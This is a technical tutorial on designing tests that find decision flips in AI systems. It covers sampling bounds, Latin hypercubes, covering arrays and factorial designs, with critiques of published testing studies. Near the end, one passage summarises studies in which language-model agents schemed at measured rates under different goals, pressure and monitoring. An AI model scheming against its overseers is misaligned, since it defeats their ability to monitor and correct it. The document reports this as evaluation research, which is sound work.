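Suppose the tester draws every factor independently and uniformly from its range, and the flip region fills a share p of the space. One setting misses the region with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, n settings all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, the tester needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, which gives

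n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

This is about 3/p when p is small.

In the reservoir example, Rule B flips the decision when factor 1 is in the top quarter of its range and factor 2 is in the bottom quarter, so p is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Rule A flips it when the ten factors add up to more than 4.5. If each factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this share equals the chance that ten random values add up to less than 2.75:

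p = (2.75^10 − 10 × 1.75^10 + 45 × 0.75^10) ÷ 10! ≈ 0.61%

The first term alone would be the answer if the values had no upper limit. The other two terms correct for settings where one or two values exceed 1.

| | Flip region | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.61% | 114 | 492 | 756 |
| Rule B | 6.25% | 11 | 47 | 72 |

With the margin visible, greedy search found a flip under Rule A in six runs, so random sampling is much slower there. Under Rule B, greedy search from the nominal case never finds a flip, but testing 47 random settings probably will.

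### What a clean result rules out

The same formula shows what the tester can conclude from n runs without a flip. If the flip region filled more than a share p of the space, the chance of such a result would be below (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures: 29 trials without a flip put the limit below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the flip region were larger than the limit, fewer than 5% of such searches would find no flips.

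A test can find no failures even when a model sometimes fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding no harmful response. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error, about 45 episodes without a failure show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If one episode fails, showing the same limit would take 77 episodes.

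The limit depends on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** If a temporary fault makes the system return "hold" for an hour, the runs in that hour count as little more than one.
- **The settings come from the distribution that p describes.** Uniform draws limit the share of the chosen box. They don't limit how often flips happen in use, where some settings are more common than others, and they show nothing about settings outside the ranges.
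- **A run in the flip region always shows the flip.** If a language-model agent changes its decision in only 60% of runs there, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), so 492 clean runs would put it at about 1% instead of 0.61%.
- **The tester counts every run.** It is fine to check the limit after each clean run, but not to dismiss a flip and start counting again, because even a system that often flips will eventually produce a long clean streak.

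After a search has found some flips, the tester may want to know whether there are other kinds. A common way to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 500 runs find four kinds of flip, two of them exactly once, the estimate is 2/500, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance that remain valid no matter when the tester decides to stop.

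### Latin hypercubes

Random settings can leave part of a factor's range untested. A *Latin hypercube* prevents this. To construct one with five points and two factors:

1. Divide each factor's range into five equal intervals. For a range from −1 to 1, the midpoints are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8.
2. Write down the midpoints for factor 1 in order.
3. Shuffle the midpoints for factor 2 and write them alongside.

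One possible result is:

| Run | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The tester can use a random value from each interval instead of its midpoint. For ten factors, the tester shuffles a separate column for each, and the design still has only five runs.

A Latin hypercube uses each interval of each factor exactly once, so if only one factor matters, the five runs still test five different values of it. But the design may miss any particular combination of values. The table contains five of the 25 possible pairs, but not the one that flips the decision under Rule B, which is 0.8 for factor 1 and −0.8 for factor 2. Only a fifth of all possible shuffles include that pair. A shuffle can even put all the points on a diagonal line, and *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) warns that Latin hypercubes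 vary greatly in how well they fill the space.

Repeating the procedure covers more combinations. Donovan, Burrage and colleagues (2015), in *Estimates of the coverage of parameter space*, show that k random Latin hypercubes of n points each cover, on average, this share of the combinations of any t factors:

1 − (1 − 1/n^(t−1))^k

Ten hypercubes of five points each (50 runs) would cover about 89% of the pairs of values for any two factors but only 34% of the triples for any three. These figures don't depend on the total number of factors.

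A larger Latin hypercube does better than random sampling under Rule B. With 36 points, exactly nine have factor 1 in the top quarter of its range and exactly nine have factor 2 in the bottom quarter. The search misses the flip only if the shuffle puts no point in both groups, which happens 5% of the time. So 36 runs give the same 95% chance of finding the flip as 47 random ones. Under Rule A, a Latin hypercube needs almost as many runs as random sampling, because it mainly evens out the effects of single factors, and these account for only about 6% of the variance in whether a random setting flips the decision.

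A Latin hypercube can be less likely to find a flip than independent random settings. Suppose a decision flips whenever two factors are both positive or both negative, which is half of the space. Two random settings have a 75% chance of including a flip. A Latin hypercube with two points puts one point in each half of each range, so either both points flip the decision or neither does. Its chance of including a flip is 50%. The 3/n limit therefore doesn't automatically apply to a Latin hypercube, and a tester who wants to quote it needs independent random settings.

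### Low-discrepancy sequences

The tester has to fix the size of a Latin hypercube in advance, because adding a sixth point to five would break the pattern. A *low-discrepancy sequence* can stop or continue at any point. For one factor running from 0 to 1, a simple version starts

1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8

Each new point falls in the middle of one of the largest remaining gaps. The Halton sequence extends this method to several factors by dividing the range of the first into halves, the second into thirds, the third into fifths, and so on through the prime numbers.

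The discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of points inside a box and the share of the space the box fills, among all boxes that start at the low end of every range. For n random points, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For a Halton sequence with k factors, it is at most a constant times (ln n)^k/n, which eventually shrinks much faster. With ten factors, however, (ln n)^10/n grows until n reaches about 22,000, so this guarantee is of little use for a search of a few hundred runs.

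Short Halton sequences can also have large gaps. The ninth factor moves in steps of 1/23 and the tenth in steps of 1/29, so both rise together for the first 22 points. If Rule B depended on these two factors instead of factors 1 and 2, the first flip would come at the 64th setting, whereas random sampling takes 16 draws on average. Scrambled versions, which shuffle the order of each factor's steps, reduce this problem.

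Some constructions also control the distances between points. *Space-filling lattice designs for computer experiments* (2026) describes regular patterns of n points in k factors in which the largest gap and the smallest spacing both shrink in proportion to n^(−1/k), the best possible rate. With many factors this rate is very slow, so the gaps stay large.

### Distances and projections

Another approach is to define what makes a set of points well spread and have a computer search for the best one. These are the main choices:

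| Design | What it optimises | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Makes the largest distance from any setting to the nearest run as small as possible | Finds every flip region that contains a ball with that distance as its radius |
| Maximin | Makes the smallest distance between two runs as large as possible | No two runs are closer than that distance |
| Maximin Latin hypercube | Does the same, but only among Latin hypercubes | Also covers every interval of every factor once |
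| Maximum projection | Keeps runs apart even when some factors are ignored | No two runs share a value for any factor |

*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) formally defines the two distance criteria. The minimax guarantee is the only one in the table that directly concerns flips. With two factors, a 6 × 6 grid puts every setting within 0.24 of a run, so at least one run falls inside any flip region that contains a circle of radius 0.25.

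A minimax design can cover the space well and still test very few values of each factor. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) shows one with 25 points for two factors that is almost a 5 × 5 grid. If only one factor affects the decision, the 25 runs test only about five different values of it. A maximum projection design avoids this problem because, as Yu and Joseph explain, it keeps points well spread for every subset of the factors. This is useful in a case like Rule B, where only two of the ten factors matter.

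A maximin Latin hypercube is a compromise between covering each variable's range evenly and keeping the points far apart. The five points in the earlier table are at least 0.89 apart, while neighboring points in a five-point diagonal design would be only 0.57 apart. Finding the best arrangement is difficult for larger designs, and *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) notes that most published methods don't guarantee the largest possible minimum distance. The tester can still measure and report the smallest distance between any two points in the design.

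The choice of criterion matters less when there are too few runs. *Competitive Comparison of Optimal Designs of Experiments for Sampling-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Janouchová and Kučerová, 2012) compares how well test designs based on eight different criteria measure the influence of each factor. On simple functions with two factors, Latin hypercubes with low discrepancy gave the best results overall. On a model of a 25-bar structure with eight factors, designs with 30 or 60 runs gave similarly poor results whichever criterion was used.

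### AIProbe

Mehta and colleagues applied Latin hypercube sampling to autonomous agents with a tool called AIProbe. It looks for failures, not changes from a nominal decision, but the sampling works the same way:

1. A Latin hypercube with 100 intervals per factor chooses environments. In Lava, a grid world where the agent must avoid lava tiles, the factors are the size of the grid and the number of lava tiles.
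2. For each environment, another Latin hypercube varies the start, the goal and the positions of objects, giving 10,000 combinations of environment and task in total.
3. The agent attempts each task, and a separate planner searches for a safe way to complete it. The planner can use the same actions as the agent but not the agent's own model.
4. If the planner succeeds where the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If no safe plan exists, the task is impossible.

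The team compared AIProbe with two *fuzzers*, programs that test software by repeatedly altering inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) starts from random situations, makes small changes, and keeps a changed situation if it lowers the agent's reward or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of events. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CureFuzz, which measures unfamiliarity by training a small neural network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. It treats a large prediction error as a sign that the situation is new.

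The table shows the average number of distinct failures in each domain, with the total in brackets:

| Domain | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9 (183) | 17 (268) | 54 (54) |
| Coop Navi (three agents sharing a space) | 52 (52) | 85 (85) | 139 (139) |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged robot) | 126 (126) | 658 (658) | 7,880 (7,880) |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 (12,000) | 1,377 (1,492) | 7,277 (7,992) |
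| Lava | 2,160 (2,212) | 213,585 (214,311) | 6,776 (6,815) |

AIProbe found the most distinct failures in four of the five domains, but CureFuzz found about 32 times as many in Lava. In three domains, at least one fuzzer found more total failures than AIProbe. Mehta and colleagues claimed an advantage in both total and distinct errors in an early version of the paper, but the abstract of the published version mentions only distinct errors.

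### Unequal budgets and impossible tasks

AIProbe tried 10,000 configurations per random seed, while each fuzzer ran for 12 hours and tried many more. So AIProbe could not have matched CureFuzz's 214,311 failures in Lava even if every test had failed. In the other domains, AIProbe's results look more impressive because it ran fewer tests, though it may not have used less computation, since its planner could spend up to an hour and a half on each configuration.

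The fuzzers' figures for ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and BipedalWalker are also identical to those He and colleagues reported, so they probably come from that earlier study, whose conditions may have differed from AIProbe's. In BipedalWalker, for instance, He and colleagues kept flat ground between obstacles so that the robot could get past them. AIProbe's planner couldn't handle the randomness in this domain, so some of AIProbe's 7,880 failures may have been on terrain that no robot could cross.

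In the Lava tests, the original agent completed all of the roughly 3,185 possible tasks, and the roughly 6,815 failures AIProbe found were all on impossible ones. CureFuzz's much larger total probably consists mostly of failures on impossible tasks too. Pang and colleagues would not count such failures as bugs, because their definition requires a situation that an ideal agent could solve. When Mehta and colleagues removed information about lava from the agent's model, the agent failed about 2,138 of the possible tasks, so the planner did distinguish a sound agent from a defective one.

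This separation is only as reliable as the planner. In Lava, a second search method classified every task the same way. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 configurations, so most of them were left unclassified.

AIProbe's measure of coverage is also hard to interpret. It divides each factor into 100 bins and counts how many combinations of bins the tests visit. The sampler spreads its points over the same bins, so nearly every test can reach a new combination, whereas a fuzzer's small changes often stay in the same bin. In Coop Navi, AIProbe's reported coverage is about 10 billion times that of CureFuzz. But 10,000 tests could reach AIProbe's figure only in a space with six dimensions or fewer, and CureFuzz's figure requires at least nine, so the two figures can't describe the same space.

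*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) compared random testing with MDPFuzz and a simpler version of MDPFuzz that does not measure unfamiliarity, giving each method 5,000 tests. Both fuzzers found more faults than random testing in six of seven domains. In the seventh, a simulated Moon landing, only about 0.5% of starting conditions caused a failure, and all three methods did equally well. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many faults as the full one, so rewarding unfamiliar behaviour did not help. In two domains, random testing found a wider variety of faults, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters.

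Mehta and colleagues did not compare their Latin hypercubes with plain random sampling, so their results don't show how much the more even spread helped.

### Configurations written by a language model

Mehta and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a language model, a description of each agent and asked it for 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. Since AIProbe used the same number, this comparison is fairer than the one with the fuzzers:

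| Domain | Failures with GPT-4o | Failures with AIProbe |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 4,890 | 483 |
| Coop Navi | 137 | 139 |
| BipedalWalker | 8,101 | 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird | 7,885 | 1,238 |
| Lava | 8,793 | 6,815 |

Two of AIProbe's totals here differ from those in the comparison with the fuzzers, although the agents and the number of configurations were supposedly the same. AIProbe found 483 failures in ACAS Xu here but 54 in the fuzzer comparison, and 1,238 in Flappy Bird here but 7,992 in the fuzzer comparison. If the lower Flappy Bird total were used in the fuzzer comparison, AIProbe would have found fewer failures there than either fuzzer.

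GPT-4o was at least as good as AIProbe at finding failures in every domain except Coop Navi, where the two were almost equal. Its advantage in Lava probably came from generating more impossible tasks, since those were the only tasks the original agent failed in AIProbe's tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's configurations cover less of the space than AIProbe's. Their figures clearly support this for ACAS Xu and Flappy Bird, but GPT-4o matched AIProbe's coverage in Coop Navi and slightly exceeded it in Lava.

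In ACAS Xu, 49% of GPT-4o's configurations caused a failure, compared with about 5% of AIProbe's. A tester who only wants to know whether a flip exists could therefore start with configurations that a language model predicts will cause one. As with most adaptive searches, the results would not show how common flips are.

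## Testing combinations of factors deliberately

Space-filling designs change every factor at once but leave the combinations of values largely to chance. A tester can also choose combinations deliberately. The most obvious ones pair a goal with a fact, because the margin depends on weights multiplied by outcomes.

### Why a goal and a fact interact

Suppose a simple reservoir system multiplies the flood damage it expects by its weight on flood protection. It releases the water when the product reaches 2.1, the value it places on keeping the water. The weight and the expected damage both start at 1, and the tester lets each rise to 1.5:

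| Weight | Expected damage | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Hold |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Hold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Hold |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Release |

Each single change adds 0.5 to the product. A tester who adds up the two effects will predict a product of 2.0 and expect the system to hold the water. The true product is 2.25, and the system releases it. If the weight rises by a and the damage by b, the product is

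(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The last term, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, is the interaction. For changes of 0.1 it would be only 0.01, so adding up single effects is accurate near the nominal case and becomes less accurate farther away.

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti show in *Interactions and computer experiments* that changing the scale of measurement can remove some interactions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each single change adds 0.41, and the two together add 0.81, above the threshold of 0.74 (the logarithm of 2.1). On this scale, the single tests predict the flip correctly. Most margins are sums of several products, though, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split this way.

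Interactions can also arise when a system switches from one formula to another, and Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that no change of scale can remove these. In Rule B, for example, when factors 1 and 2 are each set to either end of their range, three of the four combinations give the same margin. Any rescaling leaves those three equal, and if the effects were additive, the fourth would have to equal them too. A weighted sum can also switch formulas, because the margin depends on a different rival when another option becomes second best.

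### Full factorial designs

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the chosen values. The table above is an example with two factors at two values each. Raising the expected damage adds 0.5 to the product at the lower weight and 0.75 at the higher weight, and the difference of 0.25 is the interaction. A wide spread of effects in Morris's chains only suggests that there is an interaction, whereas a full factorial design shows which factors are responsible.

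The number of combinations to test rises quickly. Ten factors with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and with three values each they have 59,049. Testers who use two values often choose the ends of each factor's range, so the combinations are the corners of the box formed by those ranges.

Testing all the corners shows whether any flip exists if the nominal choice's margin over each rival changes linearly with each factor while the others stay fixed. A weighted sum behaves this way if the uncertain facts are probabilities. If a rival beats the nominal choice at some setting, we can move the factors one at a time, each to an end of its range that doesn't raise the margin over that rival. The rival stays ahead throughout, and the last move ends at a corner. So if all 1,024 corners return "hold", no setting inside the box can flip the decision.

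This argument holds even when weights multiply outcomes, unlike the convexity guarantee for single changes. But it fails for a system that releases water only when a factor is in the middle of its range.

### Fractional factorials and confounded effects

A *fractional factorial design* runs a planned part of the full design. Suppose the tester adds the demand for water as a third factor, which in fact has no effect on the product. The full design would take eight runs. To construct a half-size design:

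1. Write down the four combinations of the first two factors.
2. Set the third factor high when the first two match and low when they differ.

| Weight | Expected damage | Demand | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1.5 |
| Low | High | Low | 1.5 |
| High | High | High | 2.25 |

The average product is 1.625 when demand is high and 1.5 when it is low, so demand seems to add 0.125 although it has no effect. The effect of demand is *confounded* with the interaction between the weight and the damage, meaning the tester can't distinguish the two using only these four runs. In the other four combinations, demand would seem to subtract 0.125, so the false effect disappears when the tester runs all eight.

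Testing a larger fraction of the combinations reduces confounding. With ten two-valued factors, a standard design with 32 runs separates each factor's own effect from every two-factor interaction. Standard designs need 128 runs to also separate the 45 two-factor interactions from each other. Even these designs confound some effects with interactions of three or more factors.

### Building a covering array

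Estimating effects this way requires either the margin or many repeated answers. A tester who only wants to find a flip can use fewer runs. The four runs above contain every pair of values for any two of the three factors, which makes them a *covering array* of strength two, or a pairwise array. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use the same pattern to test combinations of operating system, processor and internet protocol. An array of strength t includes every combination of values of any t factors at least once.

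Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact minimum for two-valued factors. A pairwise array with N runs can cover at most

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five runs can cover C(4, 3) = 4 factors, and six can cover C(5, 3) = 10. The reservoir therefore needs exactly six runs. The minimum grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

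One construction that reaches the minimum works like this:

1. Set every factor high in run 1.
2. Set each factor high in two of the other five runs and low in the remaining three, using a different pair of runs for each factor. Five runs contain exactly ten pairs, one for each factor.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
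| 2 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | − | + |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + |

Here + means a high value (1) and − means a low value (−1). Each factor is high in run 1 and in a different pair of runs from 2 to 6. Any two factors are therefore both high in run 1, and each is also high in a run where the other is low. Their two pairs cover at most four of runs 2 to 6, so both factors are low in at least one of those five runs.

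### The reservoir at its extreme values

Under Rule B, the system releases water in run 3, where factor 1 is high and factor 2 is low. The array always includes that combination. A quarter of all corners have it, so testing 11 random corners has a 95% chance of finding a flip.

Under Rule A, a corner with m factors at 1 and the rest at −1 has a total of 2m − 10. The decision flips only if the total is above 4.5, which takes at least eight factors at 1. That is true of 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 corners, or 5.5%. Both rules flip more often at the corners than in the rest of the space:

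| Search | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings from the whole range | 492 runs for a 95% chance | 47 runs for a 95% chance |
| Random corners | 54 runs for a 95% chance | 11 runs for a 95% chance |
| Pairwise array, ends labelled at random | 6 runs for a 33% chance | 6 runs, certain |

The array as printed also finds the flip under Rule A, because run 1 puts every factor at 1. But this depends on the tester knowing which end of each range favours release. If the tester chooses at random which end to label "high", each run has a 5.5% chance of a flip. No labelling makes more than one of the six runs flip, so the array has a 33% chance of finding a flip.

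Under Rule B, the engineer's expectation about factor 2 is wrong, so run 1 alone would miss the flip. The other five runs protect the tester from this kind of mistake if the flip depends on only two factors.

The guarantee applies only to the values in the array, and covering more values takes more runs. A pairwise array needs at least nine runs with three values per factor and at least 100 with ten. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent's decisions vary between identical runs. Only run 3 combines a high factor 1 with a low factor 2, so if an agent changes its decision in 60% of runs at that setting, the array has a 60% chance of finding the flip.

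All ten factors in run 3 differ from the nominal case, so the tester can't tell from that run alone which of them caused a flip. To find out, the tester can return each factor to 0 in turn, which takes ten more runs. Under Rule B, the system holds the water again only when factor 1 or factor 2 returns to 0.

### Arrays with forbidden combinations

Some pairs of values may be impossible. Suppose the tester rules out a high chance of a storm (factor 7) together with a low forecast inflow (factor 6), a pair that occurs in run 6. Deleting run 6 would also remove the only test of a high factor 4 with a low factor 1. The tester can instead replace run 6 with two versions of it, one that raises factor 6 and one that lowers factor 7. The seven runs then contain every allowed pair.

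Forbidding a pair can raise, lower or leave unchanged the minimum number of runs. In one example from Serra and colleagues, five two-valued factors need six runs with either no forbidden pairs or one. A second forbidden pair cuts the minimum to five, and a third raises it to six again. Each forbidden pair removes a combination that the array has to cover but also restricts how the runs can combine the remaining pairs. Finding the smallest array becomes computationally hard once some pairs are forbidden, so testers normally use software that finds a small array without proving it is the smallest.

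Constraints can also involve more than two factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four settings of a computer system, where one type of network can't be used with a particular browser on a particular operating system. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and nine runs cover every valid pair of values.

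### How many factors software failures involve

A pairwise array is enough only if two factors can cause the flip whatever the others are. To find out how many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

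- **Medical devices:** of 109 product recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. The most complex failure needed four conditions.
- **A web browser and a web server:** one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- **NASA's Remote Agent, an AI planner that flew on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft:** testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the planning software's flaws in correctness or in reaching a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

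Later studies found a similar pattern. Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2009 that no failure triggered by an interaction of seven factors had yet appeared. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, calls the pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is needed. It warns that testing pairs alone is not enough.

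The evidence has gaps. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports contained too little information. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn describes the data as "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of six studies used errors researchers had planted. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found that "Mandelbugs", bugs with complex or indirect triggers, tend to involve more factors. An array can expose these bugs only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

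### Whether the pattern applies to AI decisions

Kuhn (2016) suggests that the pattern may come from the conditions that control branches in code. In 7,685 conditions from avionics software, the number of variables per condition was distributed much like the number of factors per fault in untested software. A program usually goes wrong in a particular branch, and it takes only a few conditions to reach that branch. Rule B works like this, and so might any planner with fallback routines and special cases.

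A weighted sum can flip a decision without any such branch. Rule A has no interactions, but at least five factors must be set to 1 to flip its decision when the others are at their nominal values. An array of strength two, three or four is therefore not guaranteed to include a flip. The number of factors needed depends on the size of the margin as well as on interactions, whereas software faults usually have no margin to overcome.

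Testers can improve their chances by setting each factor either to its nominal value or to the end of its range that should favour release. Under Rule A, 62% of these combinations flip the decision, because no factor offsets the others. However, this search never sets factor 2 to −1, so it can't find the flip under Rule B.

The original evidence applies less directly to language-model agents, since none of the studies in Kuhn's list tested one. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that covering arrays may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. Many agents act over several steps and keep earlier events in their context. The interaction rule is therefore a reason to test pairs and triples early, but flips may still exist even if an array finds none.

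### Joint failures after every single test passes

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measures how many failures single tests miss in models that answer questions about images. It varies the inputs, rather than goals or facts, in ways that leave the correct answer the same.

For each of 1,500 questions, the researchers made 20 altered images, using five kinds of change (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) at four strengths. They also altered the question's text in 20 ways, using typing errors, neighbouring keys pressed by mistake, misread characters, odd spacing or punctuation, and odd capital letters. This gave 40 single tests and 20 × 20 = 400 joint tests per question. Each joint test used the same altered image and text as the corresponding single tests. Four models took all the tests, producing 2.6 million answers.

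The table includes only questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single tests:

| Model | Questions | Failed at least one joint test | Share of joint tests failed | Failed elsewhere after passing the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.0% | 42% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.4% | 11% |

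More than a quarter of the Qwen models' questions had at least one joint failure, although about 99.5% of the joint tests passed. Each affected question failed about seven of its 400 joint tests on average. An average pass rate would hide these failures, and a few random joint tests per question would miss them.

Noise doesn't explain these failures. When Wan and Wang reran the joint failures of both Qwen models, about 90% failed again. Among matched tests that had passed, 0.3% and 0.6% failed when rerun. At least 94% of the affected questions still failed at least one test. Some grading errors remained. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single grading error would matter most, and confirmed 57.

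These failures don't prove that the changes interact, because any flip that takes two changes could also come from two separate effects that add up. Wan and Wang recorded only whether an answer passed, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

The last column shows how many failures are missed by the common shortcut of testing only full-strength changes. Wan and Wang's 25 "corners" combine each kind of image change with each kind of text change, both at full strength. On the Qwen models, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all the corners still failed another joint test. Testing all 100 combinations in which the image and text changes had equal strength still missed failures in 7% to 8%.

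This is partly because a stronger change was not always a larger version of the weaker one. The software generated each strength level separately, so a level-4 typing error could affect different words from a level-3 one, and an image could be brighter at one level and darker at another. The result therefore doesn't disprove the corner argument for linear margins, which assumes that each factor moves along a single scale. Edits to an agent's instructions often lack such a scale too, because wording a goal more strongly produces a different text.

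### Which joint tests to run first

Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions each order found:

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

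The pairwise arrays did better than random tests but worse than starting with the strongest changes. The arrays had four factors: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. But a failure could depend on one exact altered image together with one exact altered question, and so on all four factors at once. If the tester treats the altered image and the altered text as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires testing all 400 combinations. What pairwise coverage guarantees therefore depends on how the tester divides the changes into factors.

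The learned order starts with the combinations that most often caused failures in the other three models, on different images. Its advantage over the strongest-first order was clear for both Qwen models and LLaVA, but could have been due to chance for BLIP-2. The learned order needs relatively few runs only when the earlier results already exist. Testing 300 new questions took about 10,000 to 13,000 runs, while collecting the results from the other three models took another 327,000 to 420,000.

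### Studies that vary an agent's goals

Two studies of language-model agents vary goals together with other conditions. *SchemeArena* uses four factors: whether the agent has a long-term goal, whether it is under pressure, how detailed a hint it gets about pursuing the goal (none, light or detailed), and how much of its work someone monitors (nothing, its actions, or its actions and reasoning). These factors allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. *SchemeArena* tests seven setups, one of them in two versions, on 400 scenarios.

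Four of the setups form a complete two-by-two comparison of goal and pressure:

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 22% to 32% of runs showed scheming, depending on the model | 2 to 8 percentage points higher |
| Long-term goal | 74% to 81% in the four models with published figures | Little further increase |

The goal mattered far more than the pressure. Pressure also seems to add less when the agent already has a goal, but that might not be an interaction, because a rate near 80% has less room to rise. For example, an increase from 27% to 32% multiplies the odds by about 1.27, which would raise a rate of 80% to only 84%.

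The remaining setups add hints and monitoring. Monitoring only the actions raised the rate by about 5 percentage points in three models given a light hint. The main comparison doesn't include monitoring without a hint or with a detailed one, so it can't show whether the effect of monitoring depends on the hint. It also can't show whether the effect depends on the goal or the pressure. Answering these questions would require testing some of the 28 combinations the researchers left out.

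The rates also depend on how the scenarios were chosen. The researchers first ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept it only if at least one of four models schemed. Both the rates and the apparent effect of a goal would probably be lower in an unfiltered set.

The automated judge may also have inflated the rates. In a comparison with human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and it missed no scheming. Those figures are possible only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the judge recognises innocent runs. That ability matters most for the setup without a goal or pressure.

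Järviniemi and colleagues spread their runs more widely, drawing the value of each of their 12 factors independently at random for every run. They did this because the factors have about 7.4 million combinations, far too many for a full factorial. Each run provides evidence about all 12 factors, and no effect is systematically confounded with another. Their main analysis adds the factors' effects on the log odds and has no interaction terms.

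Under that model, two factors can still change the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. If each doubles the odds, together they raise a rate of 1% to about 4%, and a rate of 33% to 67%. But the model can't represent a rule like Rule B, where two factors matter only in combination. Because the values were random, the same data could also support an analysis with interaction terms. The team has published its transcripts.

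Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about filtering. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had no special effect, because the researchers tuned the scenario with the threat in place. To limit this problem, the team tried out its adjustments on randomly chosen settings and models. A tester who designs a scenario around one suspected flip can do the same.

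### Predicting combinations from smaller tests

If single and paired changes predict the effects of larger combinations, the tester can skip many runs. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung tried this in *TESTIFAI* (2026) on four image-recognition tasks and one language task. As in Wan and Wang's work, they changed the inputs in ways meant to leave the correct answer the same.

Three kinds of change, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. If the changes act independently, the prediction is a product. For example, a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. The paired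 tests show whether this assumption holds for two changes at a time. If it doesn't, TestifAI trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the single and paired results.

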